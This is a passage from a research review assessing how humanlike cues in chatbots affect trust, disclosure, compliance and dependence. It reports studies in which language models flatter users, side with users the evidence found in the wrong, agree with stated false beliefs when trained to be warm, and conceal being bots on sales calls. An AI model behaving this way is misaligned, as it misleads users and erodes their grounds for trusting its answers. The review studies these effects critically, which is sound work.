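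However, Kleinert and colleagues did not assign partners to disclose more or less, and the AI's answers may have differed from the students' in other ways, such as being warmer or better written. The correlation is also less certain than its interval suggests, because the 164 participants saw only twelve partners, six from each source. One or two unusually engaging partners could have produced much of the pattern.

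No preregistered experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a language model discloses something about itself first, kept the model's questions the same and counted the sensitive facts that users revealed. None appears to have tested one cue alone, such as a name, a face or the word "I", in this way. In the ten-country project on GPT-4o, users wrote more to the most humanlike chatbot, but longer replies do not necessarily reveal more personal information.

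A company that wants personal data could easily have its chatbot disclose first. Kleinert and colleagues point out that a person who confides in a stranger takes a risk, because the stranger may react badly or misuse what they hear. A language model takes no such risk and can produce as many confidences as its operator wants. This lack of risk might also make the technique less effective, since users who know that a chatbot has no childhood or private worries may feel no obligation to confide in return.

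## Humanlike cues and compliance with requests and advice

People can comply with an AI system by granting it a favour, taking its advice or accepting a deal. These choices carry different risks. A person who agrees to a short survey loses a few minutes, but following bad medical advice may seriously harm their health. An effect of humanlike cues on one of these choices is therefore weak evidence about the others.

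### Granting a request

*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people in Germany asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. The chatbot answered, then asked them to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. The humanlike version called itself Alex, said "I", greeted users, asked how they were and responded to their answers with empathy. The plain version did none of this. Participants knew that both versions were chatbots, so the experiment tests the effect of humanlike cues, not the effect of being told that a chatbot is a human or a machine.

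Independently, the chatbot first asked half of the participants for a much smaller favour, a rating of one to five stars. This is the foot-in-the-door technique, which relies on people's wish to act consistently with what they just did. The table shows how many agreed to fill in the questionnaire.

| | No small request first | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% | 77% |
| Humanlike chatbot | 84% | 95% |

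The humanlike cues raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 32 points if the 153 participants were evenly split. The adjusted odds of agreeing were about four times as high (interval 1.5 to 10.4), or a *d* of about 0.76. This effect is much larger than the effects on trust in the bigger chatbot experiments.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in a repeat. Of the 308 people who started, 32 did not finish, and Adam and colleagues excluded another 97 for failing at least one check on what the chatbot had done. In one check, participants had to say whether the chatbot had given its name or asked how they were. A hurried user who missed this would fail the check in the humanlike group but could pass it in the plain group by answering "no". If hurried users also tend to refuse questionnaires, the exclusions made the humanlike chatbot look more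 persuasive than it was.

The result for the small request has a worse problem, because Adam and colleagues removed 22 people who declined to give a star rating. Such exclusions are common in research on this technique, but the other group never faced that request, so its uncooperative members stayed in the analysis. If the two groups were originally equal in size and all 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, agreement in the small-request group would fall from about 86% to about 65%, below the other group's rate of about 74%. The technique may therefore have had no benefit.

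Agreeing also took no extra effort, because the conversation ended whether people clicked "Yes" or "No", and everyone then answered the study's own questions. The requests differed too, since Alex asked for help to improve itself while the plain chatbot asked for help to improve the interaction. The experiment is some evidence that people find it harder to refuse a chatbot with a friendly manner when the favour is trivial, much as some people left a robot switched on when it objected, but it doesn't show that they would give up five minutes.

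People may also comply with a machine that has hardly any humanlike cues. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants first followed a robot in an ordinary task. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot's directions, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly. This result gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 100% for the compliance rate.

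The robot was a wheeled machine with a lit sign and two arms for pointing. It had no face and did not converse. Its apparent role as an emergency guide, the urgency and the lack of a better source of information were probably enough to make participants follow it. They may also have assumed that a university would not send them into danger.

The experiment did not compare this robot with a more humanlike one, so it can't rule out that a face or a voice would have made a difference. But because everyone already complied, such cues could not have raised compliance. A high compliance rate alone is therefore not evidence that humanlike design caused it.

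### Taking advice when only the style changes

To test whether a friendly manner makes people follow advice, researchers have to change the manner and keep the advice the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this in one of three preregistered experiments on flattering AI. They took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of which the forum had decided against the writer.

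In this experiment, 804 Americans imagined being the writer and read a reply from an AI saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. Each reply had a neutral version and a warm version, which GPT-4o had rewritten in the casual tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

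People who received a reply that took their side rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (interval 1.75 to 2.39) and were 1.34 points less willing to make amends (1.03 to 1.65). The reply's style had no significant effect on either rating.

If warmth makes people more receptive to advice, it should push them towards "I was right" when the reply says so and towards "I was wrong" when the reply says that. This might not raise the average rating, but it would widen the gap between ratings after the two verdicts. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the gap was wider for warm replies and found no significant difference.

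The margins of error show how much the study could have missed. In a design with four equal groups, the margin for a difference between two gaps is √2 times the margin for one gap:

0.32 × √2 ≈ 0.45 points

Warmth would therefore have had to change the two-point gap by about 0.45 points, or roughly a fifth, to produce a significant result. This rules out tone mattering anywhere near as much as content, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would matter to a company with millions of users.

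In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a warm style seems to have raised people's moral trust in the AI adviser, their belief that it is honest and well-meaning, by 0.41 points on a 0-to-7 scale when the reply told them they were wrong (interval 0.04 to 0.78). When the reply took their side, the same coefficients imply that warmth lowered moral trust by about 0.2 points. Perhaps a kind tone makes criticism seem better meant and praise less sincere.

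I would not rely much on that result. For moral trust, the journal version reports only the difference between the two situations as significant, at −0.57 with an interval of −1.14 to 0.0. The preprint gives −0.63 for moral trust and reports the −0.57, with the same interval, for people's willingness to use the AI again. The interval's width fits willingness to reuse the AI better, so the journal version may have mislabelled the figure, but the interval reaches zero under either label.

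### The same advice from a person or a machine

In another of the three experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the neutral replies, telling some that the text came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points (interval 0.71 to 1.47), or a little over half a standard deviation. It also raised trust in the adviser's capability by 0.56 points and willingness to ask the same source again by 0.67.

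Participants trusted the supposed human more but did not follow the advice noticeably more. The label did not significantly change how right participants thought they were, how willing they were to make amends, or how strongly the verdict affected these judgements.

This weakens the case that trust increases compliance, but does not rule it out. If each standard deviation of trust moves people 0.3 standard deviations further towards the advice they receive, the label should have widened the gap between the two verdicts by about 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment had roughly a two-thirds chance of detecting that change, and could easily have missed the effect of a weaker link.

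Perceived objectivity better predicted who followed the advice. People who considered the adviser more objective were more influenced by its verdict, whichever label they saw. This is only a correlation, and participants may have called the adviser objective because they found its argument convincing. If perceived objectivity does increase influence, a cue that makes a system seem warmer but less impartial could make it less influential.

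### Moral disputes and factual questions

These null results concern disputes in which readers can judge the argument for themselves, such as whether someone should have consulted their sister before inviting guests. Readers often have to rely on the adviser's expertise for medical claims, so tone could matter more there. This may be why Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made false health answers more credible, while Cheng and colleagues found no effect of warmth on moral judgements.

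The outcomes also differ, since people can rate an answer as credible without acting on it. The German diagnosis experiment did measure whether people acted on advice, but it was too small to show whether the voice mattered.

A weight-of-advice experiment would give a clearer answer if participants saw the same numerical advice in a warm or a neutral style and earned money for accuracy. If half of the advice were wrong, researchers could tell whether warmth makes people follow all advice more closely or makes them worse at rejecting errors. If scores varied as much as Logg and colleagues found, about 800 people per style would be enough to detect a 0.05 increase in the weight of advice.

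### Selling clothes to a chatbot

An advantage of field experiments is that customers make real decisions. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, built a chatbot for an American retailer that buys used clothes. Customers described their clothes on Facebook Messenger and received a cash offer. Those who accepted gave their contact details and got a shipping label. Compliance here meant accepting the company's offer.

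The chatbot could have up to three humanlike features, each assigned at random. The first, called social presence, combined a human name, casual language, a typing indicator and read receipts. The second was a delay that matched a typing speed of 70 words per minute, and the third was a joke just before the offer. The table compares the completion rates of customers who got these features with the rate of customers who got none.

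| Humanlike features | Change in completed sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | +6.7 points | −0.4 to 13.8 |
| Two | +5.0 points | −1.7 to 11.7 |
| Three | +10.8 points | 0.0 to 21.6 |

The apparent fivefold improvement, an increase of 10.8 points from about 2.6% with the plain chatbot, is based on few sales. Only 27 of the 323 customers completed a sale with any version. About 40 should have received the plain version, and 2.6% of 40 is one person. If two more of those customers had sold their clothes, the baseline would have risen by about five points and every difference in the table would have shrunk by as much.

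Schanke and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 546 customers, using only the social presence package. It raised completed sales by about 5 points (*p* = .046), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 9.9 points. A second positive result in a real business is stronger evidence than another laboratory rating. But if the true effect is 5 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time, and both main results only just reach significance.

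The chatbots also introduced themselves differently. The plain one opened with "Hello I am an automated service bot", while the humanlike one said "Hi I'm Teddy", so the second experiment changed both the humanlike cues and what customers were told. In a separate test with 52 online workers, a chatbot that disclosed it was automated seemed more likeable than the same chatbot with a human name, which counts against the idea that concealment produced the extra sales. But that difference was not significant at the usual threshold, and liking a chatbot does not necessarily lead people to sell to it.

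### Whether friendly chatbots win bad deals

The first clothes experiment also varied the offer at random around the usual $3.50 per item. This makes it possible to ask whether humanlike features led customers to accept worse prices. Compared with the plain chatbot, the estimated effect of having all three features was:

change in chance of a sale ≈ 0.109 + 0.211 × (offer − 3.50)

The humanlike features added about 11 percentage points at the usual price, about 21 at $4.00, and almost nothing at $3.00. Customers of the humanlike chatbot apparently focused more on the price. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people start to think about fairness, or to negotiate, when the other party seems human.

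On this result, a company would gain from friendliness mainly when its offer was already good, which is the opposite of what the manipulation argument predicts. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 27 sales, and the interval for the price coefficient runs from about 0.04 to 0.38. The pattern needs a much larger test before anyone relies on it.

Schanke and colleagues also found that, with all three features, the share of customers who gave a mailing address was 11.3 percentage points higher and the share who gave a phone number was 13.6 points higher. They suggest that humanlike features may increase sales by making people more willing to disclose. This experiment recorded real names and addresses, whereas some others ask about imaginary disclosure. But customers had to give these details to complete the sale, so the same pattern would appear if the features simply made the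 deal more attractive, without changing customers' attitude to privacy.

### Telling customers that the caller is a bot

The best-known purchase experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), tested the effect of labelling a caller as a chatbot. A company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, each randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. If the undisclosed chatbot sold to 20 customers in every 100, the disclosed one would have sold to about 4.

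The experiment changed what customers believed about the caller, so it would be wrong to cite the result as the effect of a humanlike voice. It is good evidence about deception on the telephone, but a chatbot with a friendly name on a page marked "AI assistant" is different because the page tells customers they are dealing with an AI.

The label's large effect on purchases seems to conflict with its null effect on advice. A likely explanation is that customers can end a sales call as soon as they hear the word "chatbot", whereas the participants who read about a dispute had to read the reply. The label may strongly influence whether people listen but barely change how they judge what they hear. Luo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic even though it was objectively competent.

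The loss of sales was also smaller when disclosure came later in the call and when customers had previous experience with AI. Late disclosure protects the company's sales by leaving customers mistaken about who is calling for part of the conversation. If experience with AI softens the reaction, the loss of almost 80% in 2019 probably overstates what a company would lose by disclosing today.

Humanlike cues can also put customers off. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that angry customers were less satisfied with a humanlike chatbot, thought less of the company and had weaker intentions to buy from it. Crolic and colleagues argue that humanlike qualities raise unrealistic expectations, which the chatbot then fails to meet. A bank customer who is furious about a declined card might therefore react better to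 a plain reply than to a humanlike one. The result concerns intentions to buy rather than actual purchases, but it is a reason to doubt any single figure for the effect of cues on sales.

### When warmth changes the answer

The chatbots in the clothes experiment followed rules that kept most of the content constant. Instructing or training a language model to be warmer, however, can change its answers as well as its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much the answers change.

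Researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep their content. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the rewritten replies and compared these warmer models with the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

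The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but this is higher than the average for any of the four question sets, so 7.43 better represents the typical effect.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For example, if a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model might offer sympathy and agree that it was.

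Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models performed nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only to 6.99 points. The warm style, or something that came with it, therefore seems to have caused the errors.

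Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth to include empathy, informal language and "validating language". A model that learns to validate people's feelings may easily learn to validate their beliefs too, so the experiment doesn't show that a casual tone or a kind greeting alone makes a model less accurate. The models tested are also old by late-2026 standards, and developers could train a newer one to be both warm and accurate.

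Most companies that want a friendlier chatbot start by changing its instructions, which is much cheaper than retraining. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a test of this approach on two models. Errors again increased, but less than with retraining and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest increases were 14 points for one model and 12 for the other, both when users had stated false beliefs.

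Ibrahim and colleagues measured what models say and not what users accept. A simple calculation connects the two:

wrong answers accepted = error rate × share of errors that users accept

A warm chatbot could mislead more people than a plain one even if its tone had no effect on them, because it could make more errors. In an example with invented acceptance rates, if a plain chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and users accept 80% of its errors, they accept 16 wrong answers per 100 questions. If a warmer tone raised acceptance to 85% without changing the answers, they would accept 17. If warmth instead raised the error rate by 7.43 points and left acceptance at 80%, they would accept about 22.

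### How flattering content affects users

Cheng and colleagues showed in experiments that this kind of change in content can affect people. They define social sycophancy as a model affirming the user's actions or self-image whether or not this is justified. Across 11 language models, the AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where the Reddit forum had found the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

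In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The standardised differences in the table are inferred from the margins of error.

| Outcome | Flattering compared with critical model | 95% interval | *d* |
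|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 points | 0.81 to 1.26 | about 0.6 |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 points | −0.75 to −0.22 | about 0.3 |
| Trust in the model's capability | +0.43 points | 0.23 to 0.62 | about 0.3 |
| Moral trust | +0.45 points | 0.22 to 0.68 | about 0.3 |

These effects are smaller than those for the imaginary disputes, as we might expect when people already have firm views about their own behaviour. But they are larger than almost any effect of humanlike cues in experiments of similar size. Some of the evidence also comes from letters rather than rating scales. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

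Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with a critical one and did not include a neutral model. Part of each difference may therefore come from the critical model making people feel worse about themselves, so flattery alone could have a smaller effect. They say they left out a neutral model because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Users trusted the flattering model more because of the content of its replies about them, and a similar effect could confound other studies. If a researcher instructs one live chatbot to be warm and another to be neutral, and the warm one also agrees with users more often, it may earn more trust and compliance even if its friendly wording has no effect. This is harder to rule out when the wording of a model's replies is less controlled.

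Researchers can separate the effects of style and content by writing the answer first and then changing only its style, as Cheng and colleagues did for the imaginary disputes. In a live chat, where researchers can't set the answers in advance, they could at least have independent raters compare how often each version is wrong and how often it agrees with the user. A company that wants a friendlier chatbot should run the same check before release, because users who like the new version may not notice that its answers are worse.

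## Whether effects grow with repeated use

Nearly all the experiments on trust, disclosure and compliance lasted a single session, often ten minutes or less. The harms people fear from companion chatbots take months to develop, so they might not appear in these experiments.

This objection is serious because effects too small to detect in one session could add up. If a humanlike cue raised trust by 0.02 standard deviations in one session, no experiment in this field would detect it. If each of 20 sessions added the same amount, the total would be 0.4, a substantial effect. But cues may have the most effect when they are new, as Heyselaar proposed to explain the failed politeness replication. If each session added only 80% as much as the one before, the total would level off at about 0.1. Only experiments that follow people over time can distinguish these cases.

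### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more engaging voice. Independently of this, they assigned them to discuss personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical topics (such as budgeting) or no set topic. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

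The assigned conditions had no significant effects. With about 327 people per modality, a difference between two modalities is significant if the observed *d* exceeds about 0.15, so a large effect of voice on dependence is unlikely.

However, the trial was a weaker test of humanlike cues than it appears. OpenAI's report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), says that automated classifiers found emotional cues more often in ChatGPT's text replies than in replies from even the engaging voice. The text version therefore had humanlike cues too, and people assigned to a voice could also type. The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, so the before-and-after comparison misses any effect that appeared within days. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

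The OpenAI account is more favourable to voice. After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, it reports less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with both voices than with text. But this adjustment undermines the random assignment, because using voice or text may itself affect how long people use ChatGPT. Suppose an engaging voice leads ordinary users to have long conversations, while only unusually lonely people have long conversations by text. Heavy voice users will then be less lonely on average than heavy text users, even if voice has no effect on loneliness.

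People who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, and the heaviest users socialised less and had become more emotionally dependent on it by the end of the study. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day but could choose to use it more. Most stayed close to the minimum, and a small group went far beyond it. Heavy use may have caused dependence, but people who were becoming dependent would also use the chatbot more, and something else, such as a breakup, might cause both. Separating these explanations would require a trial that assigns some people to an hour a day and others to five minutes, which raises ethical problems if the researchers suspect that heavy use is harmful.

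OpenAI also tracked frequent users of the ordinary ChatGPT service. For most of them, the share of conversations with emotional content stayed flat or fell over time, while it rose for a small minority. This is evidence against steadily growing attachment in the typical user. The risk arguments may be about that minority, but *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* notes that usage records can't show whether the model or events in users' lives caused the increase.

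### Five doses of relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner much more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, *v*, which is a pattern of numbers that makes the model behave more as if it wants a relationship with the user when added to these activations:

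steered activations = original activations + λ*v*

The multiplier λ controlled how humanlike the model acted. At +1, the model was warm, joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and confided in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

In a preregistered trial, 1,996 British adults used Llama-3.1-70B at one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% finished. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy.

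The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two negative ones, averaged over the month. The standardised differences are approximate and inferred from the published margins of error.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | 0.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | 0.4 |
| Engaging | +7.4 | 0.35 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | – |
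| Likeable | +5.4 | 0.25 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | 0.1 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | 0.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Participants felt much closer to the friendlier versions but were only slightly more willing to rely on them or confide in them, and these two effects barely reached statistical significance. They found the friendlier versions no more helpful. We would expect effects to be smaller on reliance and disclosure than on perceptions if each step in the causal chain only partly determines the next.

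Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and half from people coming to like the colder ones more. A company that compares two chatbots after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much users will prefer the friendlier one a month later.

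Sadness about the week's conversations ending, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week on average. It rose roughly 0.9 points a week faster for the relationship-seeking versions than for the colder ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access for good, so it may reflect that loss as much as an attachment that had been growing all month.

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment by whether participants would give up unpaid time to say goodbye to the AI. At the end of the study, they told everyone that the servers would shut down and offered a last conversation for no extra pay. About 44% accepted, but participants were not significantly more likely to accept with the relationship-seeking versions than with the colder ones. The acceptance rate was highest for the moderately friendly version and also rather high for the coldest.

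### Dependence and wellbeing

The abstract contains a warning about "self-reinforcing cycles of demand", in which people want an AI more while enjoying it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, becoming sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. Relationship-seeking behaviour by the AI raised that share by about 4 percentage points, or one additional case for every 23 people exposed to it.

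The classification depends only on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, so two small changes in opposite directions are enough to count. It doesn't require that the person neglected work, sleep or friends, which is what most people mean by dependence, so the figure isn't a rate of addiction. The *p* value of .025 is from a one-sided test and would be about .05 with a two-sided one.

The wellbeing results are more precise. Compared with the colder versions, relationship-seeking AI changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Four weeks of short daily conversations with it therefore made very little difference to the average participant. The trial can't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, because such harm would barely change an average over almost 2,000 participants.

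Two other findings may be effects of repetition. After a month of daily conversations, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and their belief that AI is actually conscious was 4.9 points higher. In a separate trial with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, neither significant. Kirk and colleagues measured these outcomes immediately after the last daily conversation but a month after the single one, so one conversation might have had a similar effect that wore off. Measuring the daily group again a month later would have made the comparison fairer.

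### What the dose experiment did not isolate

The effects on liking and attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, apparently because the model's emotional displays and claims of lived experience put people off. In the researchers' tests of 100 models, the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak. An experiment comparing only a very plain chatbot with a very humanlike one could therefore miss the version with the largest effect.

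The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of doses. Participants who felt understood may have been responding to agreement instead of warmth, a problem Ibrahim and colleagues also found when they trained models to be warm. The vector also made the model confide in users, which can encourage disclosure for reasons unrelated to seeming human.

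The topic of conversation affected reliance and disclosure about three times as much as the model's manner did. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with sharing by 6.7. The gap in comfort grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth, the clearest sign in the trial that disclosure deepens over time. Some of that gap was built into the assignment, because people discussing personal matters have more reason to share personal thoughts than people discussing politics. Still, the evidence for privacy concerns about long-term use is stronger for what people discuss with chatbots than for cues such as names and emoji.

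### Companion apps and loneliness

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, which have no social cues. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 14 of 65 respondents in the Replika group (22%) had kept using the app, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%) had kept playing.

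This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for people who did not seek them out. But daily puzzles are designed to become a habit, so comparing chatbots with them is a strict test.

The preregistered mediation analysis found that people who wanted more social contact saw Replika as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that perceived humanness mediates the effect. But in the control group, people who attributed more humanlike qualities to word games also reported a greater social impact from them, and the slope was almost identical (0.31, compared with 0.30 for Replika). Word games are unlikely to affect people's social lives by seeming human, so some people probably just give higher ratings to everything.

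Guingrich and Graziano also summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results on whether closeness grows. In 2021 Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, and both attraction and self-disclosure declined. Chandra and colleagues studied 149 people for five weeks and found that those who had daily social conversations with newer chatbots became more attached but not more dependent. Skjuve and colleagues, cited in *The User-In-Context Framework*, interviewed Replika users and found that trust and self-disclosure deepened over time.

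Better chatbots may explain part of this difference, but so may the way participants were selected. Croes and Antheunis assigned participants a chatbot, whereas the Replika users had chosen theirs. People who find a companion disappointing usually stop using it, so a study of those who remain can find growing closeness even if the average newcomer loses interest.

The same difficulty affects the longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. A year is a much more realistic period than four weeks, but nobody assigned these users to keep or give up their companions. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers had to estimate statistically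 how the 63% who did not return might have differed.

Randomised studies from 2026 suggest that chatbots do little to relieve loneliness and may increase it. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students, in which a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment by the research network CESifo with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. However, greater loneliness does not necessarily make users more trusting or compliant.

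### Trust and compliance after weeks of use

None of the large trials shows that humanlike cues increase trust or compliance with repeated use, mainly because none has reported a good measure of either. For the ChatGPT trial, *The User-In-Context Framework* lists trust among the pre-existing traits that predicted participants' dependence. The nearest measure from Kirk and colleagues is reliance, which averages responses to two statements, one about having used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week and one about wishing to talk to it between sessions. Agreement with the second could rise without any change in compliance.

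In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who used AI more often gave chatbots higher ratings for both affective and cognitive trust. But they may have used AI more because they already trusted it. Eleven of the people interviewed for *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, described using it more often as they gained trust in it. If trust leads to use, comparing light and heavy users will exaggerate how much use increases trust.

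The study closest to the question is *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), which compared empathetic and plain versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. It measured trust, intention to follow the advice and daily steps, and all three tended to be higher with the empathetic version. However, empathy did not consistently affect how participants saw the chatbot, and 18 people dropped out. The results justify a larger trial but are not enough to estimate the effect.

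The steering trial has already collected better data. Each week, participants talked with their assigned model about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues preregistered the analysis of both tasks but left the results for a separate paper. The donation results would show whether people donate more to please a friendlier AI, and whether the difference is larger in week four than in week one.

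## Which effect sizes a risk argument can use

Each of the four risk arguments depends on humanlike cues having some effect on an ordinary user. The table gives the best large estimate for each outcome, usually from comparing a friendlier or more humanlike chatbot with a plainer one. The estimates are measurements, some inferred from published test statistics, but the ranges and quality ratings are judgements. Someone who weighs the studies differently could reasonably move the end of a range by 0.1.

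| Outcome | Best large estimate of *d* (measured) | Plausible range (judgement) | Quality of evidence (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 0.32 (interval 0.21 to 0.44) for a full set of cues | 0.1 to 0.5 | Good |
| Self-reported trust | Below 0.11 in either direction for a name, photo or friendly style | −0.1 to 0.2 | Fair: large samples, mixed results |
| Behavioural trust | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.12) | −0.1 to 0.15 | Fair: one large test, with one game |
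| Disclosure | About 0.1 for stated comfort with sharing | −0.2 to 0.2 | Weak: no large test counted sensitive facts told to a chatbot |
| Compliance | No significant effect of a warm tone on taking advice (margin of error about 0.14) | −0.1 to 0.2 | Weak: few large tests, very different requests |

The figures for perceived humanness and behavioural trust come from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, and the figures for self-reported trust come from Reani and colleagues' study of financial advice. The disclosure figure comes from a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The compliance result comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 804 people read an AI's verdict on a dispute. The compliance range leaves out the *d* of 0.76 for agreeing to fill in a bank chatbot's questionnaire, because that study was small and excluded many participants, and the favour was trivial.

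Four of the ranges include negative values because humanlike behaviour can put people off. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) reports preregistered experiments in which an AI sales representative either chatted about the flu season first or went straight to business. The small talk backfired, apparently because people found it unexpected and awkward. In the US sample of *CompanionSim*, people found chatbots that behaved like companions slightly less likeable (coefficient −0.08) and had less cognitive trust in them (−0.13). But people did not see those chatbots as more humanlike, so the result is weak evidence about how perceived humanness affects trust.

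### A rough discount on the robot studies

An author who wants larger numbers can find them in the pooled robot studies, which put the effect of humanlike design at 0.73 for trust and 0.32 for behaviour. A simple correction is to shrink these figures as much as typical published effects shrink when other researchers repeat the study. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the multiplier is 0.4:

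trust: 0.73 × 0.4 ≈ 0.29

behaviour: 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 0.13

The multiplier is uncertain. The project's interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 65%, which gives effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.41 for trust and 0.11 to 0.18 for behaviour. The pooled estimates are even less certain. Multiplying the ends of their intervals by 0.4 gives 0.09 to 0.50 for trust and 0.02 to 0.24 for behaviour.

The discount could be too harsh because the replication project selected only positive claims, whereas a meta-analysis also includes null results.

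It could also be too lenient. In the replication project, 87% of the replications that collected new data found a smaller effect than the original, compared with 70% of those that used existing data. Experiments on humanlike cues nearly always collect new data. If their effects shrank as much as those in social priming, which fell from 0.72 to 0.14, the effect on trust would be about 0.14 and the effect on behaviour about 0.06.

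An effect size of 0.29 is probably too high for text chatbots. It is well above the upper limit of 0.12 from the trust game, and also above 0.23, which seems to be the most that people's trust in a human exceeds their trust in an equally capable machine. The discounted figures are more useful for robots in the same room as the user, which no comparably large experiment has tested.

### What an effect size means in people

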